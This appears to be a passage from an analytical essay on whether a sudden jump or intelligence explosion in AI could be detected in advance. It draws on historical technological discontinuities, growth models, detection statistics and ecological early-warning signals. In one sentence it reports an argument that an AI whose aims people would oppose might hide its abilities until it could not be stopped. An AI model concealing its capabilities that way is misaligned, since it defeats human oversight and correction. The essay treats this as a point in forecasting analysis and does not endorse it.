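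Kulveit suspects that something more specific was missing, perhaps an innovation such as symbolic language, which could have appeared quite suddenly. He says Pope's argument works only if we understand what caused the human jump, and we don't. He also disputes the claim that AI wastes little of what it learns. In 2023, if someone explained a new idea to GPT-4 and then opened a new chat, the model retained none of it.

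Steven Byrnes argues in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that cultural progress requires people to produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope's argument covers only the sharing. An AI that has read everything but can't tell whether a new idea makes sense will add little to what it has read, unless a person picks out the good ideas.

Byrnes wrote before AI had proved a long-standing conjecture by itself. AI has since solved many, so in mathematics at least it can produce new ideas and tell which ones work. But Byrnes thinks the important step is to keep building on such ideas without help.

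### A threshold for accumulation

Little evidence supports the simplest version of the analogy, in which a brain or a model grows a little and becomes generally intelligent. Elephants have more neurons than we do, our species took hundreds of thousands of years to start farming, and stone tools became complex gradually. Pope's objection also refutes the idea that AI must repeat our ancestors' discovery of culture, since AI already has ours.

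A version of the threshold argument based on accumulated discoveries still holds. A population of learners can start to develop differently once it keeps and extends its discoveries faster than it loses them, even if no individual is noticeably cleverer than before. The AI equivalent would be systems that make discoveries, judge them and build on them with little human help, which is very close to the feedback threshold. Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen in two ways, through AI that contributes to AI research or AI that seeks out new data to learn from. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human case, because neither would suddenly start a process many thousands of times faster than anything before it.

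Copying a model's files loses nothing, so AI systems can't decline as Henrich believes the Tasmanians did. But perfect copying doesn't improve anything either, and Henrich's formula gives no change when α and β are both zero. AI progress therefore depends entirely on where new ideas come from and whether anyone can recognise the good ones. These were not what limited people in Henrich's model, so we can't use his critical numbers or the 600,000 years since tools became complex to predict when AI might reach such a threshold or how fast it would progress afterwards.

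Tests of individual early humans might have shown little change when culture began to accumulate, and benchmarks that test one model at a time could miss a similar change in AI. It would be more informative to count how many of AI's discoveries lead to further discoveries by AI, and how often a person has to step in between one discovery and the next.

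## Were past technological jumps preceded by visible smooth trends?

The history of technology offers more cases than human evolution does, and better records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2021) examined 38 trends (37 by another count), from the size of ships to the brightness of lamps. It looked for discontinuities, single advances worth many years of progress at the previous rate. It found ten that were each worth more than a century of progress and broke clearly with the earlier trend.

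The researchers convert a jump into years by dividing it by the previous rate of progress and subtracting the time that passed. Suppose a measure was rising by two units a year when it reached 600, and five years later it reached 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They call a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

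| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
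| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

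The list can't show how common such jumps are, because the researchers went looking for them. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked on social media, offered a bounty and searched online for steep graphs, which produced about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They dropped many for lack of data.

The data also include only a few structures from before the Pyramid of Djoser. Their heights increased from 5 to 13 metres over 7,000 years, but there are too few of them to estimate the trend with much confidence.

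Even with good data, the size of a jump depends on the expected curve. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships normally grow exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest warships, which Grace (2020) uses in *Discontinuous progress in history* as a stand-in for all large ships, had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Grace points out that the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ship sizes then stopped following the curve, and nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

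For a threshold model, the exact number of years matters less than what people could have seen beforehand. Whether the measured trend was smooth is a separate question from whether some other quantity was rising towards a critical value at the same time, as the crossings of the Atlantic show.

### Crossing the Atlantic

Over about eighty years, passenger liners gradually got faster at crossing the Atlantic. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record liner. Earlier crossing speeds showed no sign of this jump, but aeroplanes had been improving since 1903. The Wright brothers' first machine could reach 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

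But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and an aeroplane had to fly about 1,600 miles without landing to compete for the record. Sixteen years of improvement in speed therefore showed up in the record all at once. The control variable was range, its critical value was the width of the ocean, and anyone interested in aviation could find out both. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the first crossing before anyone could make it.

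The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft to have crossed by 1945 averaged 288 knots. The first rocket with enough range was therefore bound to be many times faster than any aeroplane, however gradually rockets improved. Grace thinks someone could have predicted the jump by comparing the two trends, although they would have needed figures on military rockets.

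The telegraph was harder to foresee. Ships carried every message across the Atlantic until August 1858. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, their average speed rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to 14 in 1856. This smooth trend covers only 15 years, and the study leaves out the years from 1493 to 1841 because the data are too incomplete to show whether progress was continuous.

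Meanwhile, telegraph companies were extending their lines from land to sea. In 1856 a cable crossed the Cabot Strait in Canada, which Widdicombe (2025) describes as the first link in the system that later joined Europe to America. An informed observer in 1857 would have known that people were trying to lay a cable across the ocean, but not which attempt would work. Several failed. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) recounts that the 1858 cable carried messages for a few weeks, until an engineer trying to strengthen its weak signals raised the voltage and destroyed the insulation. A lasting connection came only in 1866.

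The jump of 1858 also depends on the length of the message. Queen Victoria's greeting of 98 words took about 16 hours to send. At that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. On another measure, the rate at which a line carries data multiplied by the distance it covers, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015. (The group has since found errors on that page but thinks the conclusion probably stands.)

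Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate can reverse their order by size. The first cable made sending a short message about 32 times faster, and the second made it about 78 times faster again. The second still counts as the smaller discontinuity, because including the first cable in the trend made the previous rate of progress look about 120 times higher. Measured against the trend for ships alone, the second cable was roughly 167,000 years early.

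Some jumps had no such build-up. In 1911 physicists discovered superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. Over the next 75 years the record temperature for superconductivity rose by about 0.4 degrees a year, and the accepted theory, from 1957, seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and a year later they found another that worked above 90 kelvin. As far as anyone knew, no quantity had been approaching a critical value, and the only warning was the first ceramic, a year earlier.

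Lack of demand may have delayed the Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away. The gun was inaccurate and its barrel wore out quickly, but its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that engineers could have built something similar earlier if anyone had wanted it. Even with complete knowledge of artillery, an observer trying to predict the gun would have had to guess what generals would ask for.

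### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, kilogram for kilogram, to about twice as powerful. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, even counting the weight of its casing and machinery. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* treats the earlier progress as exponential and estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. If the earlier progress is treated as linear, the jump equaled several million years. The trend before 1945 was smooth in that it was almost flat, and extending it would not have led anyone to expect the bomb.

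Physicists' knowledge changed much faster. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret. Over the next six years, only one other physicist, Lev Landau, is known to have had the same idea. In December 1938, Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons could split uranium. The news became public in January, and Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. On 22 April 1939, Joliot-Curie's team published measurements showing that a splitting atom releases enough neutrons to keep a reaction going.

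For a short time, outsiders could see this too. On 29 April the *New York Times* carried an article on the possibility of enormous explosions from uranium. A careful reader therefore had six years' notice that a huge jump might be coming, which nobody could have learned from the record of explosives alone. But the reader had no way to estimate the date, and physicists couldn't do much better. Many doubted that any country could separate enough uranium-235, the rare form that a bomb needs. The American programme also spent two years considering only a slow-neutron design that would have fizzled.

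After 1939 the most informative quantity was the amount of bomb material, which governments kept secret. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and separating it took about 60 per cent of the American project's budget. The government spent $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. At its peak, the project employed one in every thousand Americans. Its managers could watch the factories go up and the stock of material grow, and Fermi could measure his reactor's approach to the critical point, but none of this appeared in public data on explosives.

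People still disagree about whether physics or this production effort made the bomb's arrival so sudden. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, emphasises physics. Splitting a kilogram of uranium can release roughly 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb's ratio was nearly 4,000 times lower, but it still released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as any chemical explosive. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass, so Grace argues that inventors couldn't have started with a weak bomb and improved it, and that even centuries of slow work would have led straight from no nuclear weapons to very powerful ones.

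A commenter on the essay objects that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made with low-grade plutonium blows itself apart early, and the United States later built a weapon with the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. The reply is that such a small weapon is still very powerful for its weight, and that weak bombs would have come first only if they had been much easier to make. They probably weren't in 1945, because most of the expense was in producing the material, so a weak bomb would have saved little.

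Lasers show that a large physical advantage doesn't always produce a jump. A laser can be far more intense than any lamp, but the first one had little practical use. Light intensity did jump in the 1940s, before lasers, when researchers made extremely bright flashes by exploding charges in argon. Lasers mainly changed the pace of progress. Over 65 years, mostly because of them, the intensity record grew by an average of 90 per cent a year, compared with about half a per cent before. Inventors could build poor lasers and improve them, whereas bomb material was too scarce for anyone to use a bomb's worth on a poor prototype.

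The production effort explains why the bomb arrived in 1945, though physics made a large jump almost unavoidable whenever someone built one. The Americans developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb by entirely different methods and finished them within three days of each other, which Ord attributes to strict scheduling and a willingness to spend. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time.

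Nuclear weapons may not have brought a jump in cost-effectiveness. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same explosive power from the bombs of 1946 cost about $16,800, counting only the cost of making each additional bomb, or $111,000 including development. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search harder for small improvements. Christiano makes the same argument about AI, and the bomb gives it some support. But cost per ton was a poor guide to what the bomb would do to a city, because a single aircraft could now deliver the explosive power of 20,000 tons of TNT.

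### Hidden build-up in whole economies

Some economists explain the Industrial Revolution with models in which growth changes abruptly after a long build-up that income figures don't show. One of the best known, Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (2002), describes an economy with two ways of producing goods. The old method needs land, which is in fixed supply. When this method improves, the population grows until income per person is back where it started. The new method needs only workers and capital, such as machines, so more people can use it without running short of land.

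At first the new method is too unproductive to be profitable, but it improves a little every year. Firms adopt it as soon as it can cover its costs at current wages and rents, and income per person then begins to rise. If the new method starts at a tenth of the productivity it needs and improves by 1.2 per cent a year, it becomes worth using after 193 years. Until then, output and wages are the same as they would be without the new method.

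*Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), by Oded Galor and David Weil, models a feedback loop in which a larger population produces more new ideas and better technology supports a larger population. Income per person stays low because the extra people use up the gains. But when technology changes quickly enough, parents find it worthwhile to educate their children, and educated people speed up technology further. The stagnant state, stable for thousands of years, then ceases to exist. The build-up doesn't show in income per person, but it does show in population, which roughly doubled worldwide between 1500 and 1800.

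The first kind of build-up is hard to test for, because a method nobody uses does not show up in economic statistics. The best evidence comes from methods that people first used in a small niche. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 burned so much coal that it was practical mainly for pumping water out of coal mines. Steam engines did not become good enough to pull vehicles until around 1800. Mine engineers could have watched them improve for most of a century while they had little effect on national output.

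Knowledge was also spreading faster well before factories appeared. AI Impacts finds that the doubling time for the number of books produced in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the invention of printing. That fits a hidden build-up, but printing preceded the Industrial Revolution by about three centuries. Such a series is easy to pick out in hindsight, but it's much harder to say why someone in 1600 should have chosen to watch it.

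Productivity statistics give some support for an early change. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) argues that productivity grows by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, except at rare breaks when the amount increases. Philippon finds breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930, the first about a century before the usual start date for the Industrial Revolution. The Roots of Progress connects the 1830 break with railways and the 1930 break with the electrification of factories, but finds the 1650 break less clear. It might reflect the growth of cottage industry, or just people working more than the calculations allow for.

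*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence that productivity grows by constant amounts across countries and periods. If productivity rises by one unit a year, its growth rate falls from 1 per cent at a level of 100 to 0.5 per cent at 200, so the next break may come when the economy seems to be slowing down. Philippon briefly suggests that breaks happen at random, with a probability of 0.5 to 1 per cent a year. If he is right, there was no control variable that anyone could have tracked before past breaks.

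Economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits two million years of estimated world output with three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. In the revised version, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Hanson took this as a weak hint that a fourth mode could appear within a century. If growth then sped up by about as much as it did in the earlier transitions, output would double about every two weeks.

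A sequence like this can hide a build-up even if the technology itself has no threshold. For example, farming might make up 99.9 per cent of an economy and double every 900 years, while industry makes up the rest and doubles every 15 years.

| Years from the start | Industry's share of output | Growth of the whole economy per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.5% |
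| 150 | 48% | 2.2% |
| 200 | 90% | 4.2% |

Industry grows at the same rate throughout, so measuring it separately would show a straight line on a logarithmic graph. But someone who measured only total output would see very little change for fifty years and an economic revolution a century later.

Hanson's numbers are less reliable than this mechanism. He had only two transitions to work from, and economists infer prehistoric output largely from guesses about population. World output has also never come close to doubling every 6.3 years. In his model, the economy was still moving from farming to industry in 2000, so growth should have kept rising, but output still takes about 25 years to double.

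### A base rate for AI

Of the 38 trends in the AI Impacts study, 32 per cent had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The average rate was about 0.001 such discontinuities per trend per year. Applied to AI, that rate would give about a 1 per cent chance of one in the next decade. This is closer to an upper bound than an estimate, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to have jumps.

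*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. It classifies 12 (24 per cent) as having had a big discontinuity, and offers a guess that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. For AI it suggests a 30 per cent chance of a large, robust discontinuity at some point and, if AI is the kind of technology that has one, a 2 per cent chance each year. Together these give about 5 or 6 per cent over a decade. The essay describes its adjustment for AI as unprincipled, and its classifications rest on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles.

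Neither figure transfers well to AI, because a fixed number of years is a much harder test in a fast-moving field. METR's time horizon doubles about every 131 days, so even a ten-year discontinuity would require AI to leap from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take more than 25,000 years. A sevenfold leap overnight would put AI only about one year ahead of the trend. A commenter on the essay similarly noted that raising spending on an AI project ten-thousandfold at once, from about $100 million to $1 trillion, would have put it less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power at the time.

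The choice of measure makes at least as much difference. AI Impacts found 32 large discontinuities, robust or not, in 16 trends about product features, such as the size of ships. It found none in the six trends that most closely measured what a product was for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Six trends is a small sample, but costs also tend to be fairly predictable. *How predictable is technological progress?* models the costs of 53 technologies as changing by a steady percentage, with random disturbances, and finds that this model describes the size of past forecasting errors well.

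The historical record supports Christiano's view when developers are working directly on what is being measured. It gives much less reason to expect smooth change in side effects, such as whether an AI can get past a particular defence. Another commenter on the essay argues that researchers should ask whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it, as the arrival of European ships was for the Aztecs despite steady progress in shipbuilding.

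For the feedback threshold, changes in the rate of progress matter more than jumps in its level. Grace finds a relatively sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Her count was quick, she thinks someone should check it, and it covers the same selected trends. Still, it suggests that abrupt acceleration is fairly common and that a jump in AI should raise our estimate of how fast progress will be afterwards.

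These examples do not provide a base rate for AI that improves AI, because larger ships and faster aeroplanes did not design their successors. The closest precedent is the world economy, where better technology supported more people, who then invented more technology. Hanson's series contains two transitions in two million years. They show that such changes can happen, but two are too few to give a useful probability for the next decade.

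## Why do data from before the threshold fail to separate threshold models from gradual ones?

If we can't get a useful probability from history, perhaps we can get one from the record of AI progress. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. To update on an observation, we multiply our earlier odds by this ratio.

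Suppose someone considers a threshold model and a gradual model equally likely, and AI then improves smoothly for five years. If smooth improvement had a probability of 0.9 under both models, the odds stay even. If it had a probability of 0.9 under the threshold model but only 0.6 under the gradual one, the odds become 1.5 to 1, and the probability of the threshold model rises from 50 to 60 per cent. When the data are equally probable under both models, a hundred points on a straight line separate them no better than ten.

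If a threshold model and a gradual model both predict smooth progress before the threshold, smooth data from that period cannot show which is right. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes Christiano as expecting steady growth and Yudkowsky as expecting steady growth until everyone suddenly dies. The two wanted to test their views against each other but took three months to find a question on which their forecasts differed.

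Alexander mostly sides with Christiano, but his argument is about prior probability. He argues that someone who has walked a thousand miles down a gentle slope needs more evidence to believe that a huge cliff lies just out of view than to believe that the slope continues. Yudkowsky answers that there have been cliffs before. Alexander replies that even three cliffs in a thousand miles would not make one likely in the next mile. (At that rate, the chance would be about 0.3 per cent.) The argument is reasonable, but if the ground looks the same before a cliff as it does anywhere else, the smoothness of the last mile does not strengthen it.

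Smooth data do count against a threshold model that gives a date range for the threshold. If a model places the threshold within the next ten years, with an equal chance in each year, the probability of five years without an abrupt shift is only 0.5. If a gradual model gives those five years a probability of nearly 1, and the two models start at even odds, five smooth years lower the probability of the threshold model to about 33 per cent. If the threshold model spreads the same total chance evenly over fifty years, they lower it only to about 47 per cent. Smooth data don't count against a threshold model that gives no dates at all, but such a model also predicts very little.

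### Several curves fit the same points

Even the shape of the data so far is open to dispute. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose growth slows after its midpoint, to the METR data that most people read as exponential. In this fit the midpoint had already passed, whereas METR's own sigmoids had put it far in the future. Ge and colleagues offered their curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a rigorous forecast.

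AI's time horizon has kept growing quickly, which is evidence against a sigmoid already past its midpoint. New data could test that sigmoid quickly because it soon diverges from an exponential, but a threshold model may match an exponential right up to the threshold.

The choice of scale can also create or remove an acceleration. Ord points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, if an AI makes ten mistakes in every hundred tasks, and one fewer each month, a graph of its mistakes is a straight line. But a graph of tasks completed per mistake starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and goes to infinity after ten. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like tasks per mistake. It could therefore rise sharply without any feedback loop, because AI had become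 reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

Forecasters may also not know what a given score means in practice. Alexander recounts an argument about a test of how well language models predict text, on which OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend. The commenter Gwern replied that nobody could have known from the scores alone that a model at 0.80 would be useful when one at 0.90 was largely useless (lower scores are better). A forecaster could extend the trend, predict every future score correctly, and still not know when an AI could do something dangerous.

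Christiano answered that he was willing to forecast jobs or revenue instead, and that anyone who thinks these are the wrong measures should propose others. This demand is fair but hard to meet for the generality threshold, which has no agreed control variable.

### How soon could an ideal observer tell?

Li and colleagues answer this question most exactly for the feedback loop. In their model, new ideas arrive at random times, and each one multiplies AI's capability by the same factor. If the average wait between ideas never changes, progress is exponential. If each idea shortens the average wait for the next one, progress accelerates until capability becomes infinite, which is what "explosion" means in the model.

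An ideal observer sees exactly when every idea arrives. The observer also knows the starting rate and how much each idea would shorten the wait for the next if progress were accelerating. After a fixed number of ideas, the observer has to decide whether progress is accelerating, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error in either case.

Threshold models and gradual ones are hard to tell apart before the threshold because the waits between ideas are random. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, an idea that improves AI by 1 per cent shortens the average wait for the next one by only about 0.4 per cent. The typical variation in a single wait is as large as the average wait, so the shortening becomes visible only over many ideas.

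| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer can detect acceleration earlier when progress comes from many small ideas, because random variation averages out. After 130 ideas worth 1 per cent each, AI is about 3.6 times as capable as at the start, and ideas arrive about 1.7 times as fast. After nine ideas that each double capability, AI is 512 times as capable, and ideas arrive 11 times as fast. With these larger ideas, the observer can't be confident that progress is accelerating until after the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' example.

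Li and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate a model and are not a forecast. Nobody knows how large a typical idea in AI research is, or whether "idea" is a natural unit. The model also leaves out shortages of chips and data.

More importantly for threshold models, the observer's record starts after the threshold. In the accelerating world, AI does all the research and r is above 1 from the first idea. The table therefore shows how long after the threshold an alarm could come, not how far ahead anyone could predict the threshold. While people still do most of the research, the two worlds might produce exactly the same waits.

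Even if we knew that an explosion was under way, we couldn't predict its date precisely. If each idea is the size of a doubling, the central 90 per cent of outcomes run from 9.7 to 31.9 months, even for someone who knows every parameter. This range shrinks only in proportion to the time left before the explosion.

If preparations take a year, Li and colleagues calculate that people would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months to have a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time. Chan and colleagues' example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so it would already be too late to have that chance.

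### What a real observer doesn't know

A real observer doesn't know the starting rate. Ideas that arrive quickly might mean that progress is accelerating, or that it was fast all along. The observer can rely only on changes within the record, which carry about a quarter as much information. Because information grows with the cube of the number of ideas, the observer needs about 1.59 times as many ideas (the cube root of four) to make up the loss. Li and colleagues suggest this figure but have not proved it. With 1 per cent ideas, the observer would need about 207 ideas instead of 130. In their model, the decision would then come after about nine months, with seven and a half months left.

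The strength of the acceleration is also unknown, and however many ideas the observer waits for, some accelerations will be too weak to detect from that many. Even an explosive loop can show little visible acceleration for years. Li and colleagues turn one published range for r into an illustrative probability distribution and assume that AI already does all the research. Among the cases where r is above 1, half explode within 17.3 months, but 7 per cent take more than ten years because r is only just above 1.

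The ideal observer also knows that any acceleration began with the first idea. A real observer doesn't know when acceleration might begin, so they have to keep testing for it, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a monthly test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent. Li and colleagues leave the problem of an unknown starting date open.

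Finally, outsiders see models and papers rather than the individual ideas behind them. In the example with 1 per cent ideas, about 15 arrive each month at first. A company that released a model every three months would put 46 or more ideas into each one. An outsider would then see only two releases in the time it takes the ideal observer to record 130 arrivals, and no analysis of those releases could recover the information in the individual arrival dates.

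Counting published results isn't straightforward either. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, and the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Li and colleagues use this case to show that a candidate result can be far from an idea that improves later research.

A more practical test detects acceleration better than these difficulties suggest. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method places model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale, so they can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. They then simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. With moderate noise in the data, the method detected the change within two or three months.

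But it also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none. An alarm is therefore at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, times as likely when progress has accelerated as when it has not. If someone put the chance of an acceleration at 10 per cent before an alarm, they should put it at no more than about 23 per cent afterwards. Ho and colleagues recommend treating alarms as a reason to investigate.

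When applied to real data, the method detected a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast as before. This was just below the paper's criterion of a twofold increase, and the break was detected more than a year after it occurred. The paper links the faster progress to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Public benchmarks can therefore reveal a large change of pace, but they don't show whether a feedback loop or a new training method caused it. They also can't reveal a change that hasn't started.

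### Why outside data can stay calm

The control variable may change a lot before anyone outside an AI company notices. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without visible signs. At Anthropic, for example, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026, and outsiders know this because the company chose to publish the figures. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover such internal use or don't specify what companies must report.

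Slow adoption, which Yudkowsky expects, also keeps progress from showing up in economic data. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road without affecting laboratory research. If a new AI ability takes three years to affect productivity figures, and a laboratory makes ten years' worth of progress in one year, that year's figures will still reflect AI from before the acceleration. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with aims people would oppose might hide its abilities until nobody could stop it.

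Secrecy, slow adoption and deception could each make calm public data more probable if a threshold model is true, which brings the likelihood ratio between threshold and gradual models closer to 1. These possibilities are not evidence that anything is hidden. Someone who uses them to explain every quiet year makes the threshold theory compatible with the record, but can no longer cite the record as support for it.

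### Missing data and uninformative data

The data people usually plot can't distinguish threshold models from gradual ones in advance, but other data might. Fermi predicted the layer at which his pile would become critical by working out the multiplication factor, not by extrapolating from past neutron levels.

The feedback threshold is similar in principle, because the reproduction number also has a value before the threshold is crossed. Two laboratories could have identical benchmark curves even if one had a reproduction number of 0.5 and the other 0.95. Burtsev thinks changes in this number may become detectable before the most visible phase of acceleration.

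Much of the missing information is ordinary business data. To estimate r properly, Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uncertainty about how fast AI becomes more efficient accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Better data on the efficiency of leading models would reduce that uncertainty.

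Measurements of the reproduction number could give likelihood ratios well away from 1, because someone who expects a crossing within two years has to expect the number to be rising towards 1 now, while someone who expects no crossing does not have to.

Measurements of returns would not be conclusive. Ord would count returns above his critical value as limited evidence for an explosion and returns below it as limited evidence against one, because returns can change later. He also warns that small differences near the border lead to very different outcomes, while measurements of AI are rough. An estimated reproduction number of 0.5, give or take 0.2, would show that the loop was not amplifying improvements at present, but an estimate of 0.95 with the same margin would leave the question open.

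The generality threshold comes closer to supporting the stronger claim, at least for now. If usefulness jumps when some missing ability arrives, and nobody knows which ability it is, researchers can't measure how near it is, even with full access to every laboratory. Physicists were in a similar position with superconductors in 1985, the year before the discovery of high-temperature superconductivity.

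## Can early-warning signals from ecology and physics be used on AI progress?

Ecologists also deal with thresholds whose position they can't calculate. A lake can stay clear for decades while fertiliser washes into it, then turn murky within a few seasons. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs that would work without a detailed model of the lake. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the best-known candidate, critical slowing down, in which a system near some kinds of tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks. If AI progress behaved this way, we might get a warning without knowing exactly what causes the threshold.

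### Slower recovery, larger swings

Suppose a fish population usually returns to the same size after a bad winter. Heavier fishing slows this recovery, and beyond a certain catch the population has no stable size and collapses. Just before that point, it may still be nearly as large as ever but take many years to recover from one bad winter.

Let κ be the recovery rate, so that a fraction e^(−κ) of any disturbance remains after one unit of time. (This is the Greek letter kappa, unrelated to the k of chain reactions.) If random shocks of size s keep hitting the system, the variance of its fluctuations is s²/(2κ), and the correlation between observations one time unit apart is e^(−κ).

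| Recovery rate κ | Time to make up half of a loss | Variance, in units of s² | Correlation between successive observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 5 | 0.90 |

When κ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold because the effects of old shocks pile up. The correlation rises because most of each year's disturbance remains the next year. An ecologist can calculate both from a record of population sizes, without knowing why the fish recover more slowly.

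Physicists have demonstrated critical slowing down in lasers, and biologists have demonstrated it in nerve cells. There is also some evidence from nature. In an experiment described in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

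However, Scheffer and colleagues note that the same signals can appear before a threshold where the system changes steeply without collapsing. A warning therefore shows at most that a system has become sensitive, not how bad the change will be.

### False alarms and chance collapses

The method needs a long, evenly measured record of a system that stays close to equilibrium. Conditions must also drift slowly towards the right kind of tipping point, usually a fold, where a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear.

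Detecting an early-warning signal requires a record much longer than the time the system takes to recover from a disturbance. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) derives formulas for the length required. They imply that the record must be roughly 100 times as long as the original recovery time (the inverse of the recovery rate) to detect that the recovery rate has halved. That is about two years of data for a pond that recovers in a week, and a century for an ocean current that recovers in a year.

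With shorter records, false alarms are common. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, fitted a stable model and a model approaching a fold to each of three data sets. They simulated each model 500 times and checked how well rising variance could tell the two apart. They also tried a more demanding method that compares how well the two models fit. The table shows how often each method raised a false alarm when set to catch 90 per cent of the systems that were approaching a fold.

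| Data | Observations | False alarms from rising variance | False alarms from comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated animal population | 40 | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 81% | 35% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 93% | 0% |

At best, rising variance was 1.8 times as likely in a system approaching a fold as in a stable one. For the ice core, it was slightly more likely in the stable system. These conditions favoured the method, because the simulated systems had exactly the kind of tipping point it assumes. Comparing models worked perfectly on the ice core, which had the longest record, but that approach requires a model of how the system would behave as it neared the threshold.

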